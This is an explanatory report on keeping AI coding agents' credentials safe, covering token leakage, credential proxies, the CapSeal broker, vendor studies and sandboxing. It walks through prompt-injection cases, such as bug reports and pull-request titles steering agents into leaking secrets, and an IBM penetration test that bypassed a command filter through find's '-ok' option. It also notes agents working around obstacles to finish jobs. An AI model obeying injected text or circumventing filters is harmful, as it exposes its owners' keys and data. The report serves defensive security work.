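# Can software on the host keep an AI agent's credentials and tool-call data safe?

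## How an AI agent comes to hold keys and private data

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, together with the code and commands it starts. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. Coding agents now push code, publish software packages and operate cloud servers for developers. Almost every service they use for this requires a key, so the agent, or a program it works through, must hold one. The agent also reads whatever the job requires, which may include unpublished source code, customer records or private messages.

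An agent can leak anything it can read. It may print a key into a log, paste it into a public comment, or send it to a stranger who planted an instruction in a web page. One defense is an interceptor, which is software outside the model that receives the agent's tool calls or network requests and can change, allow or refuse them. Some interceptors hold the real keys and add them only as a request leaves the machine. Engineers disagree about how much protection this gives. Some would put the key in an interceptor and consider most of the problem solved. Others would first run the agent in an isolated environment, or also treat the host machine as untrusted, or focus on making each key less useful if stolen.

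### One job, step by step

For example, a developer might ask a coding agent to fix a failing test and open a pull request (a proposal to merge the fix into the project) on GitHub, which hosts the project's code. GitHub accepts pull requests only from people with an account, and the developer proves she has one with a token, a long random string she generated on the GitHub website. She keeps the token in an environment variable, a named value that programs inherit when she starts them from her laptop's terminal.

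*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents work in much the same way. The model runs on the provider's servers and only returns text. A program on the laptop, called the scaffold (Bolin's word is "harness"), does the rest. It builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, the name of the working directory and the developer's request, and sends it to the provider. The prompt does not contain the token. The model returns a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command, read a file or call a service. Here it is a request to run the test suite. The scaffold starts the tests, ideally inside a sandbox, an environment that limits the files and network addresses a command can reach. It then appends the tests' output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the provider.

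The exchange repeats, with the model requesting the source file, proposing an edit and requesting another test run. Codex resends the whole conversation each round because it does not rely on the provider's server to store it. When the tests pass, the model requests a command that pushes the change and opens the pull request. That command reads the token from its environment and puts it in the header of an encrypted request to GitHub, which checks the token and accepts the change.

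In this clean run, the model never receives the token. It requests a command, and that command reads the token. But any other command the model requests could read it too, so in that sense the agent holds the token.

| Party | What it can read during the job | The token |
|---|---|---|
| Model, on the provider's servers | The prompt, with all tool output so far | Absent, unless some output contained it |
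| Scaffold | The prompt, every tool call and result, its own key for the model provider | Present, inherited from the terminal |
| Commands in the sandbox | The files and variables that the scaffold passes in | Present, if the scaffold passes the environment through |
| Host (the laptop and its operating system) | The files and memory of all the programs it runs | Present, in several copies |
| GitHub | The finished request | Arrives with each request |

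### Where copies of the token collect

The run stays clean only as long as no program prints the token. Suppose the test crashes and its script prints all its settings, including the environment variable that holds the token, to help with debugging. The scaffold appends that output to the prompt, so the token enters the context window, the text the model works from, and goes to the provider on that round and the rounds after it. If the scaffold keeps a transcript, the token is also on disk. The model may then quote the crash output in the pull request description, where anyone can read it.

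In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) treat this copying as a separate stage that comes before any attack. They work for Corvic AI, which has its own credential vault to promote, but this part of their paper doesn't depend on the product. They list places where a secret ends up, including conversation history, execution logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. Developers built those systems to store and retrieve text, so deleting the variable from the laptop afterwards removes only one of an unknown number of copies.

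Other copies of credentials exist before the agent starts. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains how the company secures agents that run inside GitHub Actions, its service for automated builds and tests. By default, tokens there are stored in environment variables and configuration files that every process on the virtual machine can read. An agent with shell access can search configuration files, workflow logs, SSH keys (which log a user in to other machines) and /proc, the directory where Linux exposes the state of running programs. Starting the agent without a token may achieve little if another program on the same machine still has one.

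In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how common such leaks are among agent skills. A skill is an add-on that bundles a file of written instructions with scripts the agent can run. The researchers randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills that SkillsMP, a large open marketplace, held on 12 February 2026, then used keyword searches and code analysis to narrow the sample to 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate in a container with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and planted fake credentials with a marker unique to each skill so that they could trace a leak to its source. Three runs used the skill's advertised task, and another three hid a hostile instruction in content that the skill would read. Three of the researchers then reviewed by hand all 1,427 skills that looked suspicious after these runs.

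Confirmed leaks appeared in 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, and comprised 1,708 separate issues. Of those skills, 83 were malicious by design and 437 leaked secrets through carelessness. Debug output accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in the careless group (73.5%), or 59% of all issues. A forgotten print statement in an ordinary script shows a secret on the developer's own screen, but when an agent runs the script, the secret goes into the agent's prompt. One skill for Google Workspace printed both its access token and the refresh token that obtains new ones, so anyone who could put text in front of the agent could try asking for them.

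These are exposures rather than thefts, since it takes a further step for a key in a context window to reach an outsider. The paper also counts 466 of the 520 skills as leaking in normal execution, which seems inconsistent with its own finding that 237 of them did not leak consistently until the researchers fed them hostile text. However, the code analysis handles only Python and JavaScript, and it loses track of a key once a script copies it into another variable, so the true rate on SkillsMP may well be above 3.1%. Rates on other marketplaces could be higher or lower.

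### Keys that work for whoever holds them

These copies matter because the developer's token is a bearer credential. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard on the subject, defines a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use without proving possession of a cryptographic key. GitHub receives the same string whether it comes from the developer's computer or a thief's.

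Ganesan (2026) observes in *Agent Authenticator* that agents mostly inherit these secrets from whatever the developer already has, such as access tokens, a cloud login, or a publishing key in a configuration file. The developer chose them for her own use, and they often permit far more than one job needs. The token in the example has to reach only one repository, but it may well open every repository the developer can reach.

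Agents pick up further keys through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 as a common way to connect AI applications to outside services. An MCP server is a small program that connects the application to a service, such as a database or a calendar, and presents that service to the model as a set of tools. The server usually has to log in to the service. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, found that most servers receive long-term keys as command-line arguments or environment variables, often from a configuration file that the host application manages. It found this pattern in the official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab.

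Papers on agent security, including Ganesan's, often report that of 5,205 MCP servers, 88% need credentials, 53% use static keys and 8.5% use OAuth. Under OAuth, the user approves an application's access and the service issues it a token, typically with a limited scope and a short life. The figures come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a survey by Astrix, a security company that sells credential management for agents. Skverer presents them much more tentatively than the papers that cite him. His team had a language model classify each repository from its README file, and nobody examined the code. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, so the percentages describe fewer than 4,000 servers. The classifier could not identify the credential type for 26.4% of servers, and Skverer doubts its judgement of whether a server needs credentials at all.

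The 88% figure appears to be the sum of the other shares, including the unknowns. Without the unknowns, about 62% of servers use a credential that the classifier could identify, and among these, static keys outnumber OAuth by roughly six to one. That ratio is more reliable than the 88% figure. Among servers that take API keys, 79% read them from environment variables, as the developer's own tools do in the example. OAuth would shorten how long a stolen token works, but Ganesan points out that it also issues bearer tokens by default.

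### Error, injection and hostile code

The simplest way for the token to leak is by mistake. After a failed push, the model may list the environment variables to check whether the token is set, which puts the token in the prompt. It may also commit a settings file containing the token along with the fix. Kenney and colleagues list ordinary model error alongside attacks as a trigger for leaks. Leaks can also result from workarounds, because a capable model that meets an obstacle will often try to get around it. GitHub's engineers warn that agents will try almost anything to finish a job and have more ways to do so than one would expect. In these cases, the token can become public without any outsider trying to obtain it.

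Prompt injection lets an outsider give the agent instructions. The agent reads text that other people wrote, such as bug reports, web pages and library documentation, and that text reaches the model in the same prompt as the developer's request. An attacker can write a bug report about the failing test and include a paragraph telling any agent that reads it to put the contents of the environment in its reply. The attacker doesn't need access to the laptop, only somewhere to post text that the agent will read. Kenney and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found no published defence that fully prevents prompt injection.

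Ganesan collects several real cases. In 2025, a malicious issue in a public repository led an agent connected through GitHub's MCP server to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents in a public pull request. The attacker never obtained the token, because the agent used it on the attacker's behalf, within its permissions. In 2026, a crafted pull-request title took over several coding agents in automated build systems and made them leak the repository's secrets through the code host itself.

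Hostile code running beside the model can do harm without manipulating the model. If a criminal has taken over a library that the failing test depends on, the library's install script runs with the developer's own rights when the agent installs it. The script can search the disk, read /proc and open its own connection to the internet. Ganesan's example is the 2025 compromise of Nx, a package of software-building tools, in which malicious versions harvested 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The malicious versions also used AI command-line tools they found on those machines to help with the search.

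A mistaken model, a model steered by an attacker, and malicious code can look identical from outside, since in each case a process on the laptop sends a token somewhere it should not go. GitHub's engineers therefore assume the worst of any agent. The three differ in how hard they try to get past a defence. A mistaken model will usually stop when a connection is refused, though a persistent one may try another route. A steered model will try what the attacker's text suggests and perhaps some ideas of its own. Malicious code has its methods already written, and its author may have studied the defence beforehand.

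### A hook in the scaffold or a proxy on the host

An interceptor can sit in two places. One is a hook inside the scaffold, which runs when the model requests a tool call, before the scaffold carries it out, and can run again on the result before it enters the prompt. This hook has more context than any other check, including the tool's name, the arguments and the developer's original request. It can block a request to read a file that contains a cloud password, or redact text in test output that looks like a GitHub token. Chen and colleagues recommend that scaffold makers add this kind of redaction.

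A proxy on the host is a separate program through which the sandbox's network traffic has to pass. It receives the destination of each connection and, if it can decrypt the connection, the contents. This covers traffic from every program in the sandbox, whether or not a tool call mentioned that program, but the proxy isn't given the developer's request. GitHub's design for Actions puts three such programs outside the agent's container: a firewall, a proxy that holds the key for the model provider, and a gateway that holds the keys for MCP servers.

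A hook on tool calls and a network proxy catch different leaks on the developer's laptop. If the model asks to run the tests and a compromised library inside them sends the environment variables to an unfamiliar server, the hook receives only a short, legitimate command, but the proxy can refuse the connection. If the model instead reads the cloud password file, the hook can block the read. The proxy receives only a somewhat longer prompt going to the model provider, which it has to allow for the agent to work.

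Who can switch off a check also depends on where it runs. Ganesan's cases include coding agents whose safeguards failed because settings files in a repository bypassed the prompts that ask the user whether to trust it. The scaffold was taking configuration from the repository, which was the untrusted input. A separate program on the host avoids this weakness if it accepts no settings from the project and the agent cannot write to it.

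### Anderson's three requirements

The US Air Force faced a similar problem half a century ago, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It had to assume that one of them, a legitimate user who could write and run any program, was hostile. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for an expert panel, proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. An agent on a laptop resembles the hostile user fairly closely, because it has legitimate access, it can run programs, and nobody can vouch for its intentions.

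Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

- It must always be invoked. Later writers call this complete mediation: every access passes the check, and no other route exists.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that the user can alter protects nothing.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise no one can know that it meets the other two.

Builders most easily forget that last requirement. Anderson's panel argued that if a test team tries to break into a system and fails, the only safe conclusion is that the system's security is unknown. Confidence has to come from examining the mechanism itself, which is practical only if the mechanism is small.

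Anderson applied the requirements to the HIS 635, a Honeywell machine of the period, and its operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs called on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, so the hardware's check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the check would not have met the requirements either, because it was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too large to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

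Many defences for agents also do poorly on these questions. A hook in the scaffold is not invoked for what a test script does after it starts. A proxy on the host is always invoked only if all traffic leaving the sandbox must pass through it, and a proxy that decrypts traffic, interprets several protocols and stores keys may no longer be small enough to verify. Anderson added that if the check does not apply to some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. Codex has such programs, since Bolin writes that its sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from MCP servers are responsible for their own guardrails. By Anderson's rule, when a developer adds an MCP weather server to her coding agent, that server becomes part of the software that protects her GitHub token.

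## The case for keeping keys in a proxy outside the agent

Engineers who favour a credential proxy, an interceptor that holds the real keys, argue that nobody can make a language model keep a secret reliably, so neither the model nor any program it can run should ever receive one. "Agents should never see your secrets," said Vlad Matsiiako, the chief executive of Infisical, when the company launched its Agent Proxy (Infisical, 2026). Infisical sells software for managing secrets, but the reasoning holds regardless of that commercial interest. An ordinary application fetches a key and uses it only as its programmers intended, whereas prompt injection can redirect an agent.

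Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) argue in *CapSeal* that keys are at risk because text can steer an agent and the agent is connected to the outside world, so it can both use a key and reveal it. A model can reveal a key without reproducing it whole, by rephrasing it or passing it along inside the arguments of a tool call, and a filter that searches for the key's exact text may then miss it. Ganesan, who would go further and replace bearer secrets altogether, similarly objects that under current practice an attacker can persuade the agent to bypass the controls that protect its keys.

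Key-management services from HashiCorp and Amazon, which predate AI agents, perform operations with a key on a program's behalf without ever handing the key over. Jin and colleagues point out that these services rely on the calling program being trustworthy, which is a poor assumption when a stranger's bug report can change what the program does. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, many agent frameworks still guide developers to keep keys in unencrypted environment variables.

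Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026), which announces a proxy for the company's hosted sandboxes, compares the approach with two alternatives. Putting an ordinary token in the sandbox is simple, but the operator then has to rely on a workload they can't fully trust and keep replacing the token in case it has leaked. An identity token is safer because it only proves who the agent is, and the agent exchanges it for a very short-lived access token, but many services don't support such exchanges. A proxy works even with services that accept only a plain key, because they receive the same request they would without it.

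### The swap, step by step

Suppose the developer from the earlier example puts her coding agent behind a credential proxy. She stores her GitHub token with the proxy, either on the laptop outside the sandbox or on another machine. The agent then opens the pull request as follows:

1. A launcher starts the agent with a placeholder, a worthless string, in the environment variable that used to hold the token. It also sets variables that route web traffic to the proxy and make programs in the sandbox trust the proxy's certificates.
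2. The model requests the command that opens the pull request. The command reads the placeholder and prepares a request with the placeholder in the header, just as it would with the real token.
3. The command connects to the proxy and requests an encrypted tunnel to GitHub.
4. The proxy answers in GitHub's place, using a certificate for GitHub's hostname that the proxy issued itself. The command accepts the certificate and sends its request, which the proxy can now decrypt.
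5. The proxy looks up the hostname in its list of services and finds the entry for GitHub.
6. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token.
7. The proxy opens its own encrypted connection to GitHub, checks GitHub's genuine certificate and forwards the request. GitHub's response returns by the same route.

Decrypting the request is the most complicated step. TLS, the encryption behind https addresses, is designed to stop anyone between the two ends from reading or changing a message. Anthropic's guide to deploying Claude Code securely explains that a proxy that only relays an encrypted connection cannot add a key to it. The proxy therefore has to impersonate GitHub, and a thief who obtained its signing key could impersonate GitHub too, to any program that trusts the proxy. To limit this risk, Infisical keeps the root signing key on the Infisical server and gives the proxy only a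 lesser key whose certificate expires after seven days, according to its *Security & Architecture*. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a separate certificate authority for each sandbox, so one stolen signing key should affect only one sandbox.

The entry for a service determines which requests receive a key and where in the request the key goes. According to Infisical's documentation page *Proxied Services*, an entry can specify a host, a port and the beginning of a path. The owner then chooses which parts of the request the proxy searches for the placeholder: the path, the query string, the headers or the body. Most services expect the key in a header, but some, such as Telegram, expect it in the path.

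This choice matters because the proxy swaps the placeholder wherever it finds it in those parts. Suppose the proxy also searches the body of requests to GitHub. The failing test crashes and prints its settings, including the placeholder, and the model quotes the output in the pull request description. The proxy would then replace the placeholder and publish the real token. Infisical calls the choice of parts the security boundary for this reason. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes an experimental option, for Docker's own agent sandboxes, that replaces a placeholder anywhere in a request to the chosen hosts. This is convenient for unusual services but carries the same risk.

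Some proxies can add a credential without a placeholder from the agent. Cloudflare's sample code, for example, adds a token to any request for github.com. Infisical can also overwrite a header this way, but it offers placeholders because some client programs check for a credential before sending anything. Agents also often won't attempt a request without a realistic-looking key.

The swap has technical limits, but most of them don't expose the key. Infisical's proxy doesn't substitute keys in compressed bodies, bodies over 10 MiB or WebSocket traffic (sent over a connection that stays open for messages in both directions). If a request goes out without the swap, the service receives the placeholder and refuses the request, so the job fails.

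Large providers already ship this design. Alibaba Cloud's *Outbound request header transformation* describes replacing placeholders after decryption in the same way, and InfoQ (2026), a trade publication, listed credential injection among the main security improvements when Cloudflare's sandboxes became generally available. Apart from InfoQ's report, these sources are vendors' accounts of how their own products should behave, and they can't replace testing those products with attacks.

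### Leaks that disappear and leaks that remain

If a proxy swaps in the real token only in the header, most of the accidents in the running example become harmless. The crashing test still prints its settings, and the output still enters the prompt, the transcript and perhaps the pull request description, but it contains only the placeholder. The same is true if the model lists its environment variables after a failed push or commits a settings file. If the agent obeys a bug report that tells it to post its environment in a reply, the attacker receives a string that GitHub will not accept. A compromised library that searches the disk and /proc finds no token. The debug statements that Chen and colleagues found behind most careless leaks in agent skills would also print only a placeholder, if the proxy had replaced that secret.

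Kenney and colleagues divide an attack into five stages: a secret enters the system, copies of it spread, something triggers a leak or misuse, the secret authorises an action, and a stolen copy keeps working afterwards. They argue that separating the key from the agent removes the first two stages "by construction". This protection does not depend on a filter recognising the key or the model refusing a request for it.

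Keeping keys in a proxy also protects them when programs ignore the proxy. Anthropic warns that some do, including the standard fetch function in Node.js unless the developer changes a setting. A program that connects directly to GitHub sends the placeholder or no credential, and GitHub refuses the request. The proxy can therefore protect keys without meeting Anderson's requirement that a check must always be invoked. Source code and customer records don't get the same protection, because an outsider can read them without the proxy swapping a placeholder for the real value.

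A proxy protects a key only if the agent can't reach a copy somewhere else, and that can be hard to arrange. GitHub's engineers wanted agents in GitHub Actions to have no access to secrets, but coding work requires compilers, scripts and other tools that are already installed on the virtual machine. Installing them in the agent's container would have duplicated that setup and required opening the firewall to more addresses. Instead, the engineers give the agent read-only access to the machine's whole file system and cover selected paths with empty directories. The agent could still read any secret in a path they forgot to cover.

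New tokens can also arrive while the agent works. An OAuth login returns one in the service's response, and a proxy that only edits outgoing requests would let it through. Docker's proxy normally completes the login on the host and gives the sandbox a stand-in value. But an add-on can switch off this masking, and some third-party agents don't support it. A login inside the sandbox then stores the real token there.

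Infisical's design leaves the agent with one live credential, a short-lived token that identifies it to the proxy. Infisical says this token cannot fetch any secret and can only send traffic through services the agent could already use. An outsider who stole the token would therefore try to reach the proxy and use its keys, which is presumably one reason the company advises customers to keep the proxy on a private network that only agent machines can access.

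The larger gap is that a proxy doesn't stop the agent itself from misusing its access. The 2025 attack through GitHub's MCP server would work just as well behind a proxy, because the proxy would attach the real token to every request the manipulated agent made. GitHub's engineers add that an agent without secrets can still overwhelm a project's maintainers with pointless issues and pull requests.

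Even so, an attacker who can only misuse a key is worse off than one who has stolen it. A thief can use the key from his own computer for as long as it remains valid. An attacker who steers an agent needs the agent to keep running, can reach only the services that the proxy matches with a key, and leaves a record of every request if the owner keeps the proxy's logs. Recovery is also easier, because the owner can replace the key in one place without searching for copies in transcripts and memory stores. Cloudflare's proxy uses a new key on the next request, and Infisical's does so within a minute by default.

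The proxy becomes a more attractive target because it holds every agent's keys in one place. Anthropic counts storage in one secure location among the benefits of the design, but Kenney and colleagues give a counterexample. On 1 June 2024, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, disclosed unauthorised access to secrets that customers had stored for their hosted applications, and advised affected users to replace their keys. The researchers stress that this doesn't prove that anyone took or abused every key. Still, a company that adopts a proxy has to protect it better than it protected the scattered keys.

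### A broker that carries out the request itself

An ordinary credential proxy forwards requests that the agent writes. If the developer's token can delete repositories, and the proxy adds it to every request sent to api.github.com, a manipulated agent can delete a repository. Jin and colleagues object that such a proxy leaves the agent too free to redirect requests or change their contents. Their system, CapSeal, instead uses a broker, a program on the host that approves a narrow action in advance and then performs it with a key the agent never receives.

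The agent reaches the broker through MCP, so the broker's functions appear to the model as ordinary tools. First the agent's process opens a session over a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. The operating system identifies the calling process to the broker, so one process cannot pass itself off as another. The agent then requests a capability, permission for a specific kind of action. To open the pull request, it might ask for permission to send a POST request (one that submits data) to a single path on api.github.com, with a body that fits a named schema. The schema lists the fields the body may contain and the type of each.

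The broker's policy may grant this, refuse it or require further approval. If the policy grants it, the agent receives a handle that refers to the permission but contains no key. Each time the agent uses the handle, it must also send a rising sequence number, a random value it has not used before and a timestamp. The broker accepts the call only if all three are valid, the session is active, the handle has not expired and the agent is within its quota of calls. A CapSeal handle leaked in a public comment is useless outside the session that produced it, unlike a GitHub token, which anyone who reads the comment can use.

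For a web request, the broker checks the method, host and path against the permission it granted. It then checks the request's size and headers, refuses any authorisation header the agent supplied, and compares the body with the schema. If everything matches, it adds the key and sends the request itself. It also removes credentials from the response, which would help protect tokens that a service returns during the job.

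CapSeal differs from an ordinary proxy partly in its defaults. Infisical's entries can restrict a key to one path, and Cloudflare's proxy runs whatever JavaScript its owner writes, including a few lines that refuse any request other than a GET, the method for reading. But the owner has to think of adding those limits, while an agent under CapSeal must ask for a particular scope before it can do anything with the key. CapSeal's schema is more distinctive, but it can't distinguish a legitimate pull request from one with customer records in its free-text description, because both have the same fields.

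### Why CapSeal does not lend out a signing socket

CapSeal differs most from a forwarding proxy in how it handles SSH, the protocol developers use to log in to other machines and often to push code. SSH keys come in pairs. The server stores the public half, and the user proves that she has the private half by signing a challenge from the server. Developers often keep the private key in a small program called an SSH agent (unrelated to AI agents), which signs challenges for other programs that connect to it through a socket.

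Docker's sandboxes make that socket available to the AI agent. As Docker says, processes in the sandbox can request signatures but can't read or copy the private key. The key is therefore as safe from copying as a GitHub token behind a proxy. But a process with access to the socket can use the key to log in to any server that accepts it and that Docker's network policy allows, and can run any command there that the user could.

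Jin and colleagues reject this arrangement because a program that only supplies signatures has little control over what happens after the login. CapSeal's broker instead logs in and runs the command itself. The permission specifies the remote machine, the user name, the approved command prefix and the maximum number of arguments. It also caps the output, at 2,048 bytes in the researchers' example, and forbids forwarding a signing socket over the connection.

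Before running anything, the broker compares the remote machine's public key with a value set in advance in the permission, so an attacker can't substitute another server under the same name. The paper's sample request illustrates this check poorly because its fixed value is just "ssh-ed25519", which is a type of key and would not identify a particular machine. The value may have been shortened for print.

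With this design, existing tools that expect a signing socket will not work until someone adapts them to send the broker a request. A developer who pushes code over SSH many times a day would notice. Jin and colleagues consider this loss of compatibility reasonable in a research prototype. They also treat as out of scope an attacker with administrator rights on the host, who could read the key from the broker's memory.

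### What CapSeal's tests measured

The researchers compared CapSeal with two baselines that gave the secret directly to the agent. They tested three scenarios each over HTTP, the protocol of web requests, and SSH: a legitimate task, a prompt designed to extract the key, and a prompt requesting an action outside the permitted scope. Scripted programs ran fixed prompts against real services on the researchers' own equipment.

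Over HTTP, both baselines exposed the key in every trial, while CapSeal exposed it in none. All three systems completed every legitimate task. None leaked an SSH key, and none carried out an unauthorised action over either protocol.

These results cannot show that CapSeal's checks on method, path, body or command prevent misuse, because the systems without CapSeal scored equally well. The attempts at misuse may have been too weak to succeed against any of the systems. The one clear difference, over HTTP, confirms that a process without a key cannot print it, and a plain forwarding proxy would presumably also score 0.000. The tests support the general case for keeping keys away from agents, but provide no evidence that CapSeal's broker is safer than a simpler proxy. The confidence interval for unauthorised use also extends to 3.7%, which corresponds to about 100 trials per scenario. The prompts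 were fixed, whereas a real attacker would adapt after a failure.

The speed measurements are more informative. Across 500 requests per system, the median HTTP request took 0.309 milliseconds through CapSeal and 0.160 milliseconds directly, a difference of 0.149 milliseconds. For SSH, CapSeal added 0.208 milliseconds to a command that took 7.470 milliseconds without it, excluding login time. Real internet connections would add their own delay, but the checks add almost no time compared with how long an agent waits for its model.

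CapSeal was also faster than two other defences, whose overheads for HTTP were 0.232 and 0.736 milliseconds. But Jin and colleagues had rebuilt both from public descriptions and left out the live model calls, so this ranking is weak evidence about the original systems.

### Corvic's study of its own vault

Kenney and colleagues tested Security Vault, a commercial product from their employer, on 27 September 2026. The vault gives code in a sandbox only the name of a connector, a record that links a key to the address of one service. When the code contacts that address, the vault adds the key outside the sandbox. The researchers ran two sets of Python probes in the sandbox, one using a connector for GitHub and the other using one for FRED, an economic data service run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They wrote down the expected result of each probe before running it.

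All 16 probes that the researchers scored for security passed. One was a positive control, in which a request to GitHub succeeded as a logged-in user even though the code had supplied no key. This control was needed because a sandbox with no working network connection would also have passed many of the other probes. The researchers found nothing resembling a key in the sandbox's 20 environment variables or in the /proc record of them, and none of the 12 common credential files they looked for existed. Requests to the internal addresses where cloud machines get their credentials timed out.

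Other probes tested destination binding, the rule that a key may go only to its named service. The code contacted three echo services, websites that return a copy of each request they receive, and none of the copies contained a key. While the GitHub connector was attached, a request to OpenAI's API failed because it carried no credentials, so the vault had not sent GitHub's key there. These checks rule out the crude error of attaching the key to every request.

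The FRED connector failed because its configuration put the key in an authorisation header. FRED requires the key in the query string, so it returned an error saying the key was missing. The researchers scored this separately from the 16 security probes because it exposed no secret. It is still a practical problem for any proxy, which must be configured to send each key in the way the service accepts. Infisical supplies ready-made settings for more than 30 services and acknowledges that building them by hand is error-prone.

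Kenney and colleagues ran sixteen probes on their own product, using two connectors, and they acknowledge that this is little more than a functional check. They did not test redirects, in which a service sends the client to another address, or DNS rebinding, in which an attacker changes which machine a hostname points to after the hostname has passed a check. Either could matter for a proxy that uses hostnames to decide where a key may go. They also did not test an attacker who controls the approved service. Because they fixed the probes in advance, the study cannot show what a steered agent would attempt.

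The researchers also scored eight threats before and after adding a vault. They used their own judgement to rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, then multiplied the two. They warn against reading the products as probabilities.

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Key sent to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
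| Key found inside the sandbox | 20 | 4 |
| Connector with excessive permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

The researchers work for the vendor and had reason to make the reductions look large, so the small ones deserve more attention. The score for excessive permissions falls by only a quarter, the smallest proportional drop of the eight, because moving a key into a vault does not change what the key permits. The developer's token, if it can write to every repository she owns, can still do so from inside the vault. Kenney and colleagues conclude that a vault is necessary, but that its owner also needs narrower permissions and a separate check on each action. The score of 12 for prompt injection may be too favorable to the vault, since they did not measure how often an injected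 agent misused a connector.

### Keys in a healthcare company's agent fleet

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes an audit of nine AI agents in production at a healthcare technology company, which found exposed credentials on three of their machines. Maiti is vice-president of trust at Commure, which is also in healthcare technology. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that gives each agent shell access and its own machine. Another AI agent carried out the audit on 11 March 2026 and found 12 API keys in one agent's shell startup file, including a GitHub token and credentials for Amazon's model service. On two of the machines, any process could read configuration files full of credentials, and a third machine had an exposed Amazon key in its startup file. The other six had no serious findings.

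Maiti's solution is to run a credential proxy in a sidecar, a second container next to each agent's container. The agent sends a request without a key to the sidecar at a local address, and the sidecar adds the key and forwards the request to the real service. Because the agent addresses the sidecar directly, the sidecar doesn't have to intercept connections meant for other hosts. The sidecar also limits the rate, size and destination of requests. An attacker who took over the agent could use the sidecar while in control, but the agent's container would hold none of the 12 keys.

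The paper's abstract overstates the evidence by describing this architecture as deployed. Maiti later calls the version with sidecars the current migration target, and his comparison of security controls over time also lists it as a target. He gives no results from agents running with sidecars, and the paper's 90 days of data come from the older virtual machines. His claim that the design eliminates this whole class of exposure is therefore based on how the design works, much like the vendors' claims.

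Those machines do illustrate why cleaning up scattered keys is a poor alternative. The audit agent removed the exposed keys from the startup files on the day it found them, but it saved backups of the files, which presumably still contained the keys. Maiti does not report that anyone replaced the keys. He also lists several other files with tokens on the agents' machines as findings that are still open.

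## The case for isolating the agent first

A credential proxy can take one token out of the agent's reach, but a developer's laptop usually holds several others. Engineers who put isolation first argue that a proxy protects only what the agent cannot reach by another route. They would first run the agent where it can reach the host's files, processes and network only through routes the host provides, and then add a proxy on the route to the internet.

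*Secure Agent Environment*, a guide from Teleport, which sells access control for servers and databases, describes four layers: sandboxing, identity, access controls and audit. Each layer depends on the one below it. Without sandboxing, an agent can open network sockets and use credentials that the access checks never cover, whatever identity the system has given it. That violates Anderson's requirement that a check must always be invoked, which a proxy can't meet by itself.

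*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines four open-source agents and points out that a sandbox works only if it covers every relevant effect. IronClaw sandboxes the tools it calls directly but not those it reaches through an MCP server. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs the whole agent in a sandbox, which the researchers say removes most of this concern.

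### Two penetration tests at IBM

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks by a team at IBM Research on two proprietary agent products in 2025. One was an assistant that proposed fixes for GitHub issues. Its terminal tool had a filter, a hook of the kind described earlier, that allowed only listed commands, rejected certain options and blocked output redirection.

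The testers got past it with two permitted commands, sed and find, which edit text and search for files. Both can also start other programs through lesser-known features. The developers had banned find's "-exec" option but not "-ok", which does the same thing after asking for confirmation. An outsider could therefore write an issue with instructions hidden in its formatting, wait for the repository's owner to tag it for the assistant, and have the assistant run any command.

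The container around the assistant determined what the testers could reach next, and it restricted them very little. They opened a connection from the container to their own server and typed commands through it. They then found that the container could read cloud storage that held copies of other customers' repositories. The second product, a platform for building chatbots, ran its users' Python code in a container with no limits on outgoing connections. That container held certificates, the addresses of internal services and data left over from earlier sessions.

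The tests covered only two products, and the team did not repeat the attacks with better isolation, so the results can't show how much it would have helped. They show that a filter on tool calls may fail completely because of one overlooked option, and that running an agent "in a container" can provide very little isolation.

### What each kind of isolation intercepts

To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the hardware. Isolation techniques differ mainly in which software handles these calls and how much of that software the agent shares with the rest of the machine.

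**Operating-system sandboxes** let a program use the host's kernel but restrict what it can request. Most sandboxes on Linux combine several mechanisms. Namespaces give a group of processes its own view of the file system, the network and the list of running programs. Seccomp filters system calls, so a sandbox can block calls that a test suite never needs, such as one that loads a new kernel. Landlock limits a process and everything it starts to listed file paths. A container is mostly a combination of namespaces and limits on memory and processor time, often with a seccomp filter. The equivalent sandboxing mechanism on macOS is Seatbelt.

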